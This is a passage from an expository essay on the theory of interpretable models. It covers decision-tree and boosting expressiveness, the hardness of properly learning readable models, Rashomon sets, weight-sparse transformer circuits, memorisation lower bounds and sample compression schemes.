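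A vote over many readable tests need not be readable either. In *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026) studied how much such votes can express. They considered sets of points on which, for every labelling and every distribution, some test has an error of at most (1 − γ)/2. By the minimax theorem, a weighted vote can then produce every labelling of the set. They proved that the largest such set has at most a constant times V/γ² points, where V is the VC dimension of the tests, and that some vocabularies reach this limit. For tests that compare one of d features with a threshold, V grows only with the logarithm of d, but the largest set grows roughly as √d/γ as long as d is below 1/γ². Boosting can therefore express far more than the simplicity of the individual tests suggests.

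Depth can also overstate how hard a rule is to follow. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) considers rules that apply a small decision tree repeatedly across a graph. It proves that for some small trees, a constant number of repetitions gives a rule that a computer can evaluate quickly but that no decision tree of polynomial size can represent. In the worst case, writing l rounds of a tree of depth r as one ordinary tree requires a size on the order of 2^(r^l), which is about 134 million for three rounds of a tree of depth three. A person could still understand the small tree and the instruction to apply it three times. The paper also gives a way to extract the small tree from a trained network, assuming that simple linear measurements of the network's internal values reveal the tree's intermediate steps.

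If a full tree would be too deep, a smaller one can classify some inputs and pass the rest to the original model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) gives algorithms for learning such trees. The tree's own tests determine which inputs it passes on, so a user knows when the explanation applies. For the disk without a margin, a tree can use three tests to find which of eight sectors a point is in, then two more to identify points that are clearly inside or outside the disk. If the inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 4 around the disk, this tree classifies 97 per cent of them without error and passes on the rest. If the inputs are concentrated close to the circle, however, it passes on nearly all of them.

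The theorem concerns only "yes" and "no" answers, although many models also produce a score. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the opposite problem, whether a network with one hidden layer can imitate a tree. Kumar measures the complexity of the network's score by how sharply it bends. In one dimension, if a score climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, its slope changes by a total of 200, and if the score jumps suddenly, the total is infinite. A network of finite complexity can match a box-shaped rule exactly if a fixed threshold turns its score into an answer. But its score cannot equal the tree's 0-or-1 output everywhere, and closer approximations can require greater complexity. A small tree can therefore match all of a model's answers without explaining how the model's score changes between "yes" and "no".

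Bressan and colleagues do not consider how to find a small tree or how much data this would take. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) builds on results showing that the search can be computationally hard even when a small tree exists. Bressan and colleagues also explain the whole classifier, whereas explaining a single output requires only one path through a tree.

### What counts as a simple feature

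Any classifier c becomes interpretable if c itself is added to the tests. The tree then needs only one test, whether the network outputs yes, and it outputs the result. Requiring finite VC dimension does not prevent this, because adding one test to a vocabulary raises its VC dimension by at most 1. The theorem therefore applies whether or not anyone understands the vocabulary. Someone has to judge separately whether the tests are simple, just as someone has to approve the models in Dziugaite and colleagues' framework.

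For the same reason, a proof that c is not interpretable by H can mean that H is a poor choice. The disk needs deep trees only because half-planes fit curves poorly. For a trained network, researchers may not know in advance which features are suitable, and a set of everyday concepts may not include the feature that would make the tree small. If they find that feature by studying the network, they still have to explain what it means, which may be as hard as the original problem.

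Familiar names do not solve this problem. The essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a small causal model in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The model looks transparent, but its calculations would be the same if random strings replaced the labels. Someone would then have to work out what each variable corresponds to in the world, which is also the main problem in interpreting a neural network. The same problem arises if a decision tree's test for "round" differs from the reader's.

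A commenter on the essay accepts this point but considers the title too strong. If one system solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the smaller one is easier to interpret because a reader has fewer meanings to work out. If the systems have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither is interpretable in practice. A tree's depth and size are useful measures for the same reason, since they limit how many tests a reader has to check against the world.

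Sometimes the inputs already consist of named features. *Pando* (2026) describes language models that learned decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from descriptions with ten named fields. Each set of decisions came from a randomly generated tree that tested one to four of the fields. To the extent that such a model has learned its task, a tree of depth four or less accounts for its answers, however many weights it has. The tree predicts the model's answers on inputs of this kind, but the model may compute them differently, and the paper doesn't claim that it follows the tree's steps internally.

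## The cost of requiring the learner to output an interpretable model

Bressan and colleagues established when a small tree exists, but a learner still has to find one from examples. Dziugaite and colleagues found that requiring a readable model can raise the error, lower it or make no difference. The requirement can have a more serious effect on how long the search takes. For some concepts, a perfectly accurate readable model exists, but if a standard conjecture is true, efficient learners can find only longer, less readable ones.

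### Accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues study empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner outputs the model with the fewest errors on the training examples. Let H be the full hypothesis class and H_I the approved models within it. A learned model's error on new inputs has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which remains even with unlimited data. The estimation error is the additional error that results when the learner, seeing only a sample, chooses a worse model.

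H contains every model in H_I, so restricting the learner to H_I cannot reduce the approximation error. But it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the sample by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between a model's error on the sample and its error on new inputs, over all models in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most a constant times √((V + ln(1/δ))/m), where V is the class's VC dimension and m is the number of examples. V is never larger for H_I than for H.

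Suppose the best model in H is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs and the best in H_I on 3 per cent. With 1,000 examples, let the estimation error be 10 percentage points for H and 2 for H_I, and let both shrink in proportion to 1/√m:

| Examples | Total error with all models | Total error with approved models only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 3.2% |

The restriction more than halves the error when data are scarce, and it raises the error only when there are more than 16,000 examples. If H_I also contained a model with an error of 1 per cent, the restriction would never raise the error in this example.

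A smaller class does not always reduce the estimation error much. The bound covers the worst distribution, and on the actual data even a very rich class may behave like a small one, so restricting it may help little. The estimation error also shrinks faster when the class contains a nearly perfect model, in proportion to V/m instead of √(V/m). Ignoring constants, at m = 10,000 examples a full class with V = 100 and a nearly perfect model has an estimation error of about 1 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for an approved class with V = 25 but no such model.

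The analysis requires the judges to approve models without looking at the training examples. If they approved only the model that fits the sample best, H_I would have one member and a VC dimension of zero. The bound would then give a tiny estimation error even if that model had memorised the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open the problem of approval that depends on the training data.

Their analysis explains why the published evidence conflicts. Some health care researchers report that they had to give up accuracy to get a readable model, while others report readable models that do equally well or better. Either result can occur, depending on the task, the class and the amount of data. Accuracy is a reason to accept an opaque model only if the best approved model is clearly worse, and no general theorem determines whether it is.

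### A readable formula that is hard to find

Even if H_I contains a perfect model, a learner may run out of time before finding it. Dziugaite and colleagues call the resulting extra error on the training examples the optimisation error. Their example is a three-term disjunctive normal form (DNF) formula, which is an "or" of three conjunctions. In the 1980s Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn these formulas unless NP = RP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve while never wrongly answering "yes" and wrongly answering "no" at most half the time. Most theorists believe the two classes differ.

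*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* outlines a proof that turns graph colouring into a learning problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The colouring problem is to decide whether the vertices can be coloured with three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. The proof uses one feature per vertex. It creates a positive example for each vertex, with every feature except that vertex's own. It also creates a negative example for each edge, lacking only the features of the edge's two ends.

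For a triangle, the positive examples are 011, 101 and 110, and the negative ones are 001, 010 and 100. The three-term formula "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3" fits all six, and three colours are enough for a triangle. With four vertices all joined to each other, the positive examples have three features and the negative ones have two. The natural rule, "at least three of the four features", takes four terms, and the graph needs four colours.

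In general, three colours are enough exactly when some three-term formula fits the examples:

- Given a colouring, the term for red requires the feature of every vertex that is not red. A red vertex's positive example satisfies this term, because the only feature it lacks is one that the term ignores. An edge's negative example fails it, because at least one end is not red and the example lacks that feature. The same holds for the other two colours.
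- Given a formula, colour each vertex by a term that its positive example satisfies. Suppose both ends of an edge got the same colour. Each end's feature is present in one of the two positive examples and absent in the other, so the shared term can neither require nor forbid it. The edge's negative example has all the other features, just as the positive ones do, so it would satisfy the term too, which contradicts its label.

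A fast proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem. A graph with 100 vertices and 200 edges gives 300 examples. If the learner draws from these at random and must achieve an error below 1/300, its formula must fit all of them. The learner finds such a formula with high probability when three colours are enough. Otherwise no such formula exists, and a quick check of the output against the examples reveals an error. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

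### The longer formula that is easy to find

An improper learner can avoid this search by outputting an equivalent "and" of clauses, a form called 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form). Each clause takes one condition from each term, so "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" becomes eight clauses, such as "a or c or e". The learner treats each possible clause as a new feature and learns a conjunction of these features by the usual deletion method.

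A rule can require or forbid each feature, so 20 features give 40 possible conditions and 40³ = 64,000 ways to fill the three places in a clause. Removing duplicates and clauses that are always true leaves 9,920. A learner, unlike a person, can go through them in a moment. If the three terms have six conditions each and share no features, the original formula has 18 conditions. The exact rewriting has 216 clauses with 648 conditions, and the learner's output also includes any other clause that the examples have not ruled out.

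Searching over 3-CNF formulas is easier but requires more data. At error 0.05 and confidence 0.99, the bound for finite classes gives about 1,400 examples for three-term formulas and about 138,000 for 3-CNF. Restricting the output to three-term formulas, the readable form, would reduce the data needed by a factor of almost 100 but make the search intractable in the worst case.

Converting the output after learning does not avoid the problem. If a fast program could turn every learned 3-CNF formula into an accurate three-term formula whenever one exists, learning followed by conversion would be a fast proper learner. Allowing a few more terms doesn't help either. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* describes a result for two-term concepts, where the output may have up to k terms for any fixed k. Unless NP = RP, no efficient learner can guarantee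 an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k. For k = 100, this is 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

A readable model can therefore exist without an efficient learner being able to output one. Some of the learned 3-CNF formula's answers are still easy to explain. Whenever it answers "no", the input violates at least one clause, so three conditions are enough to explain that answer correctly, such as "feature 2 is absent, feature 9 is absent and feature 14 is present". A "yes" is harder to explain from the formula as written, because the input has to satisfy every clause.

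Classes that aren't readable can also be hard to learn properly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Allowing a larger class may make that search easier too. The difficulty comes from requiring one exact form of output, whether or not people can read it.

### Decision trees

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the smallest accurate decision tree is also hard to find, even for a learner that can choose inputs and see how the concept labels them. Their setting covers someone who has an accurate but unreadable model and wants a small tree that imitates it. The problem remains hard if the tree may be wrong on some small constant share of inputs, and even if the learner receives a complete description of the concept,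 so the difficulty does not come from missing information.

The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard. Each feature again stands for a vertex, and the rule is "yes, if exactly two features are present and an edge joins their vertices". When every feature is absent, the answer is "no". If the tree's path for this input tested neither end of some edge, the input with only those two features present would follow the same path and get the same answer, which would be wrong. The vertices tested on the path must therefore form a vertex cover.

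This rule alone does not prove the theorem, because the rest of the tree can be much larger than that path. For a graph with 100 vertices and 200 edges, a vertex cover of size 50 guarantees only that some tree has at most 20,250 tests. For another graph of that size, whose vertex covers all have at least 60 vertices, every tree needs at least 260 tests, so the two ranges overlap. Koch and colleagues construct an enlarged rule that multiplies the part of the tree size that depends on the cover. With a multiplier of 10,000, the first graph has a tree with at most 2,520,000 tests and the second needs at least 2,600,000, so the size of the smallest tree distinguishes the graphs. They also identify a small set of inputs that is enough to force a tree to be large, so a learner cannot avoid the difficulty by ignoring rare cases.

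However, anyone with a drawing of the graph can understand the original rule, because they only have to check whether an edge joins two vertices. The hard part is finding the smallest tree that expresses the rule, and a person may not need that tree.

*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* strengthens the theorem to cover learners that may output trees larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as 100. For a concept with s leaves and n features, the running time and tree size of the best known general method, from 1989, can both grow as n to a power proportional to log s. If that power is exactly log₂ s, the method can turn a 64-leaf concept over 100 features into a tree with 10^12 leaves, which nobody could read. Koch and colleagues point out that efficient learners with queries exist if the output can instead be a formula with three alternating layers of "and"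 and "or".

### When an unreadable model does not help

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that improper learning cannot solve the problem for trees when the learner has only random examples, if a common cryptographic assumption holds. This question was open until recently. Under the assumption, no efficient learner can learn every decision tree with up to N leaves over N features, whatever form its output takes. The result even covers rules that depend on only log₂ N of the features, such as 10 out of 1,024, but the theorem describes growth as N increases and does not set a limit at any particular size.

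The assumption concerns learning with errors (LWE), the problem of distinguishing slightly noisy equations in n secret numbers from random ones. Vardi assumes that no algorithm can do this in time 2^(O(n^β)) for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. Standard encryption methods also rely on LWE being hard, but usually require a weaker assumption.

In the proof, the concept is the rule for decrypting a message with a secret key. Anyone can produce any number of labelled examples by encrypting random bits with the matching public key, using the encrypted message as the input and the original bit as the label. A learner that predicted the labels of new messages would break the encryption.

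Ordinary decryption uses the whole message, so the rule would not be a small tree. Vardi therefore replaces the message with tables that list the result of each part of the calculation for every possible value of the corresponding part of the key. Decryption then reads only one entry in each table, at a position the key determines. If the key is ten numbers from 0 to 99, ten tables of 100 entries are enough, as are five tables of 10,000 entries. With larger tables, the rule reads fewer features, but there are many more irrelevant ones.

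Vardi's theorem limits what one can conclude from the hardness of learning trees properly. On these distributions the learner fails whether or not its output has to be readable, so the readability requirement does not cause the failure, and there is no capable but opaque learned model. Three-term DNF formulas better support the claim that efficient learning can produce unreadable models, because the improper learner succeeds on them.

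Vardi's theorem does not apply to learners that make queries. Someone who already has a trained model can query it as often as they like, so they can still use the efficient learners that rely on queries.

### Worst-case data and unproved assumptions

These hardness results all concern learners that must succeed on every distribution, and the proofs use distributions that encode difficult problems. Learning can be much easier on other distributions. Koch and colleagues contrast their theorem with a 2022 algorithm that uses queries to learn trees properly when all inputs are equally likely. For trees with s leaves and data with n features, it runs in almost polynomial time, s^(O(log log s)) times a polynomial in n.

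The same is true of DNF formulas, since only one input in 2^t satisfies a term with t conditions when all inputs are equally likely. Dropping every term with more than six conditions from a three-term formula therefore changes its answer on at most 3/128 of the inputs, or about 2.3 per cent, so a learner can concentrate on short terms. In the colouring proof, by contrast, the positive examples lack only one feature each, so they can satisfy very long terms and the learner cannot ignore those terms.

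Real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed, and a user may not know whether a guarantee applies to their data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a method that learns a decision tree and tests whether the data are suitable for its guarantee under the uniform distribution. It runs in time (n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))), which is slower than polynomial time. If the data fail the test, a readable model may still exist, and another method may find it easily.

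The hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions, which is unavoidable with current techniques. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that if RP = NP, almost all commonly studied classes have efficient learners that use a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. An unconditional proof of hardness for one of these classes would therefore also prove that RP ≠ NP. It would be surprising if these assumptions were false, but there is much more doubt about whether theorems that rely on worst-case distributions apply to real data.

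### Many good models

Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova argue that simple, accurate models often exist for real problems. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a hypothesis class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If many models fit about equally well, some of them may be simple. Dziugaite and colleagues interpret this as the case where the best approved model is only slightly worse than the best overall, so lower estimation error makes up for the difference.

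This case comes with a guarantee. Suppose H_I is finite and contains a model whose error is within γ of the best in H. A learner that minimises errors over H_I then outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error exceeds the best in H by at most

γ + √(2 ln(2|H_I|/δ) / m).

For conjunctions over 20 features, with 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.023. If the best conjunction is within one percentage point of the best model in H, the learned conjunction is within 3.3 points of that model.

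A large Rashomon set need not contain a simple model. Suppose the true rule is "an odd number of the 20 features are present" and all inputs are equally likely. Let H contain all conjunctions and every rule that matches the true one on at least 95 per cent of inputs. There are about 2^300,000 such rules and only 3.5 billion conjunctions, so nearly every member of H is accurate, but every conjunction is wrong on about half of the inputs.

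A large Rashomon set contains a simple model if the simple models are spread throughout H. For example, suppose each model is a weighted sum of ten features, with weights between −1 and 1, and call it simple if every weight has at most one decimal place. Rounding the best model's weights to one decimal place changes each by at most 0.05. If no change that small raises the error by more than the chosen margin, the rounded model is in the Rashomon set. The set's size matters in this case because the set includes every model whose weights are all within 0.05 of the best model's.

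Counting weight settings can also exaggerate how varied the good models are. Reordering the 100 units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about 10^158 settings that compute the same function, so they increase the count without adding a simpler function.

The evidence that simple models are common comes from particular applications. Dziugaite and colleagues cite Rudin's examples of interpretable models that matched the state of the art, including some cases where choosing one improved performance. They also cite a 2018 method that did as well as uninterpretable classifiers on several health-care tasks. These cases show that readability does not always reduce accuracy. They are weak evidence about general-purpose language models, for which nobody has found a comparably capable model simple enough to read as a whole.

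Even when the Rashomon set contains a simple model, the learner still has to find it. In the colouring proof, a perfect three-term formula exists whenever the graph can be coloured with three colours, but no efficient learner can always find it unless NP = RP. The argument from Rashomon sets therefore gives a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee a fast search.

### Networks trained to be readable

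Ordinary training does not reward a neural network for using a simple method. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned to add two-digit numbers. The network spread information about each symbol across all positions in the text, which made its method very hard to follow even though the task is simple. The paper argues for adding an interpretability constraint to training.

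Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining parts and the connections between them form a circuit.

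At the same overall prediction error, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks, which have no such limit on their weights. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the string has to end.

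Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake the network would make. The network determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute this average and cause the network to close the list with too few brackets. It did, and such lists caused the same mistake in dense networks of similar ability. A successful prediction on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the circuit's small size.

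For a network of fixed total size, making it sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, a larger network has more ways to place the same number of connections, so the best network that satisfies the constraint can be more accurate. The trade-off at one size is therefore not a fixed limit on what readable networks can do.

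The main drawback is the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar capability. They also had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems. Gao and colleagues expect that these sparse networks will never match the most capable models. They infer this from the inefficiency of sparse computation, and no theorem shows that an interpretable network of that capability cannot exist.

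They also tried to explain an existing dense network by training a sparse network together with linear maps that translate between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other mark. If this worked for larger models, the capable model would not itself have to be sparse, but the results so far cover only small networks and two simple tasks.

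### How much of a sparse network people can understand

A circuit's small size is only a proxy for how well people can understand it. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The parts they describe in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

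A circuit can also perform a task differently from the full network. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits were enough to perform the tasks, and that removing them severely damaged performance. But they removed parts of the network by fixing them at their average values, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori reproduced their main results on tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name, then presented four lines of evidence that the circuit extraction method gives unfaithful circuits. The sparse network may still be easier to understand than a dense one, but a short, readable circuit could misrepresent how it works.

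Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks and circuits in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage. Restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 per cent. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text, and had to pass reliably on ten new samples:

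| Network | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained on short stories, which have the same architecture. Between these two, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. In the sparse networks, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions had a reliable rule.

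These rules describe where a weight matters but not what it contributes there. Even in the best network, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of those weights may still be explainable, because a weight can have several unrelated uses and the test allows only one short rule per weight.

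## How much incompressible detail accurate models must hold

Some of the weights that no short rule describes may store parts of facts that follow no pattern. If accurate models must store many such facts, no training method can produce an accurate model with a short description. Theorems about rare cases show that some tasks do require a lot of storage, but theorems about compression show that for many hypothesis classes a few examples can determine a model that fits all the data.

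### Rare cases

Trained networks often fit nearly every label in their training data, including wrong ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason accuracy can require this. The theory treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. The learner is not given the frequency of each subpopulation, and for many of them it cannot infer the label without an example.

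Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples. Its true frequency may be close to 1/n, in which case storing the label will help with future inputs. It may also be so rare that it will probably never appear again, and then storing the label is useless. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner can get the benefit only by storing the useless labels too. Feldman proves that

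expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · s,

where s is the expected number of these single examples that the learned model mislabels. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once.

One numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 8,500 of the examples (17 per cent) are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent, because many subpopulations do not appear in the training data.

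The extra error depends on the long tail of rare subpopulations. If there were 1,000 equally common subpopulations, each would appear about 50 times in 50,000 examples, and almost certainly none would appear only once. The extra error also depends on labels that the learner cannot infer from other examples. If one short rule gave the right label for every subpopulation, a learner that found the rule would not have to memorise anything.

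Some evidence comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can influence the model. Feldman cites a study in which such a method lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on house numbers. These results fit the theory but support it only weakly, because the noise these methods add can also make it harder to learn patterns shared by many examples.

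If the 8,500 labels follow no pattern, a model that gets them all right must contain about 28,000 bits of information about them, which is only 3.5 kilobytes. But an explanation that leaves out these labels will be wrong mostly about rare subpopulations, which could be serious if they are, for example, patients with unusual diseases.

### Storing whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, construct tasks in which the learner has to store most of the content of many examples, not only their labels. One construction, with illustrative numbers, is as follows:

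1. Create 1,000 clusters. Every input is a string of 1,000 bits.
2. For each cluster, fix each position with probability 0.2, and choose the fixed values by coin flips. Each cluster then has about 200 fixed positions.
3. To produce an example, pick a cluster at random, copy its fixed values and fill the other positions with new coin flips. The label is the number of the cluster.

Suppose the learner has one example from each cluster. It cannot determine which 200 bits are fixed, because in a single example a fixed bit looks the same as a random one. It can still store all the examples and match each new input to the closest one. The new input agrees with the stored example from its own cluster in about 600 positions, the 200 fixed ones and half of the rest. It agrees with a typical example from another cluster in about 500 positions, and with the closest of the 999 wrong ones in about 550,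 so the learner is almost always right.

If the learner saves space by storing only 250 positions of each example, the right cluster and the best wrong cluster each match in about 150 of them, so the learner is right only about half the time.

Brown and colleagues prove that cleverer methods of saving space also fail. For suitable versions of the task, with n examples of d bits each, every learner whose error is close to the minimum outputs a model that contains at least a constant times nd bits of information about the training examples. They measure this as mutual information, which here is how much someone who already knew every cluster's fixed positions would learn about the training data from the model. This information is therefore irrelevant to prediction. They also prove that, for the task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the model must contain almost all the information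 in a large subset of the examples.

This holds only when few positions are fixed. If the strings had a million bits and a fifth were still fixed, storing 1,000 bits of each example would be enough. The proofs also assume that the clusters are unrelated, so examples from one give no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification of language and images, although they expect weaker results to hold without it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theorems extend to typical datasets.

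The storage requirement also falls as the data grow. With 11 examples from a cluster, on average fewer than one of the 800 random positions has the same value in all 11, so the learner can identify the fixed positions. Storing 20 of these takes ten bits for each position and one for its value, or 220 bits per cluster instead of 1,000. An input from another cluster matches all 20 only about once in a million. For longer strings the saving can be much larger, because the storage needed grows with log d instead of d. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds that memorisation is necessary in settings where the learner has only one relevant example.

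The rule with 20 positions and the model that stores whole examples both label almost every input correctly, so they agree on almost every input. This makes the short rule a good approximate explanation of the long model, even though no learner with one example per cluster could have found that rule. So even if every accurate learner must output a long model, that model may still have a short explanation that is nearly always right.

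### Short models and small samples

Occam's razor theorems apply the bound for finite classes to models of limited length. If a learned model fits all m training examples and takes at most b bits to write down, in a language chosen in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A 10,000-bit model that fits 100,000 examples therefore has an error of at most about 6.9 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. A 100,000-bit model is long enough to list every yes-or-no label, and its bound of 69 per cent is useless. The theorem shows that a short model that fits the data will predict well, but it doesn't rule out long models that also predict well.

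Descriptions of at most b bits can specify only finitely many models, which is too few even for all thresholds on the real line. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth removed this restriction in 1986 with sample compression. A compressor keeps at most k examples from a labelled sample, perhaps with a few extra bits. A reconstructor must use only these to output a model that labels the whole sample correctly.

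The standard example is the class of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, which label the points inside them "yes". Four examples are enough to recover the labels of a sample of any size. Suppose the positive examples are (2, 3), (4, 1), (5, 5), (5, 8) and (7, 4). The compressor keeps the leftmost point (2, 3), the lowest (4, 1), the highest (5, 8) and the rightmost (7, 4). The reconstructor outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all four, which runs from 2 to 7 horizontally and from 1 to 8 vertically. This rectangle contains (5, 5), which the compressor dropped. It also excludes every negative example, because it lies inside the true rectangle, which contains all the positive examples and no negative ones.

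Compression also guarantees accuracy. A sample of 1,000 examples has about 41.6 billion subsets of at most four. Each subset determines a rectangle without using the other examples, so the remaining examples, at least 996 of them, test it independently. A rectangle with error above ε classifies them all correctly with probability at most e^(−996ε). When ε is 0.03, this probability multiplied by the number of subsets is still below 1 per cent. The learner's rectangle therefore has an error of at most 3 per cent, with confidence 0.99.

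### The sample compression conjecture

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every PAC-learnable class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension d. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every such class does, but their schemes have size exponential in d. Sally Floyd and Warmuth's sample compression conjecture, published in 1995, is that a constant times d examples are enough.

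In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues came much closer in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. Their scheme keeps at most a constant times d² log² d examples, plus some extra bits. A multi-agent AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. Chernikov (2026) cites it in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* and notes that the conjecture remains open.

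Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme and the new one by Cai and colleagues both reconstruct the labels by a majority vote of concepts from the class. The minimax theorem, which Bressan and colleagues used for decision trees, guarantees that a suitable set of voters exists. The hard part is identifying these concepts for the reconstructor. Cai and colleagues order all the concepts in advance, then group together those that give the same labels to a set W of unlabelled points. The first concept in each group becomes a voter.

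A threshold classifier on a line outputs "yes" for every value at or above its threshold. The points 3 and 7 divide these classifiers into three groups: those with thresholds at most 3, above 3 but at most 7, and above 7. In general there are at most (|W| + 1)^d groups. The compressor also keeps some labelled examples, which the reconstructor uses to compute each voter's weight.

The theorem describes how the scheme's size grows with the VC dimension d, but its constants are very large. For d = 10, the proof's upper bound on the number of examples the scheme keeps is more than 800 billion, so it gives no useful guarantee for smaller samples.

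The compressed sample may also be no help to a reader. If k examples are kept, the output is a vote among as many as (k + 1)^d concepts, which may be unreadable even if each concept is a short rule. Chernikov constructs schemes that always return a single member of the class, but their size is also exponential in d. In both cases the reconstructor knows the whole class in advance and has unlimited time to search it, so the sample, like a training recipe, can specify a model without explaining it.

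The link between learning and compression is also weaker with more than two labels. With infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes have no compression scheme of fixed size. Cai and colleagues describe one for which the compressed size must grow almost in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size.

### Rules and exceptions

The memorisation and compression theorems are consistent because the size of a compressed sample depends on the VC dimension. Rectangles have VC dimension 4. If 50,000 subpopulations can have any combination of yes-or-no labels, the VC dimension is 50,000. Cai and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any compression scheme that stores no extra bits must sometimes keep at least a fifth as many examples as the VC dimension, which here is 10,000.

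Many real tasks combine shared patterns with separate facts. Suppose there are 50,000 cases with ten possible labels, and a short rule gives the right label for 90 per cent of them. Listing every label without using any pattern takes about 166,000 bits. The rule with a list of exceptions takes about 39,000 bits, of which 23,000 record which cases are exceptions and 16,000 record their labels. The rule saves about three quarters of the space, but almost all the remaining bits describe exceptions. English past tenses have this form, since one rule covers most verbs but people have to learn "went" and "brought" separately.

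A model may also combine the examples it has memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. A full explanation of such a model would have to include both the memorised examples and how the model combines them.

### Bits per parameter

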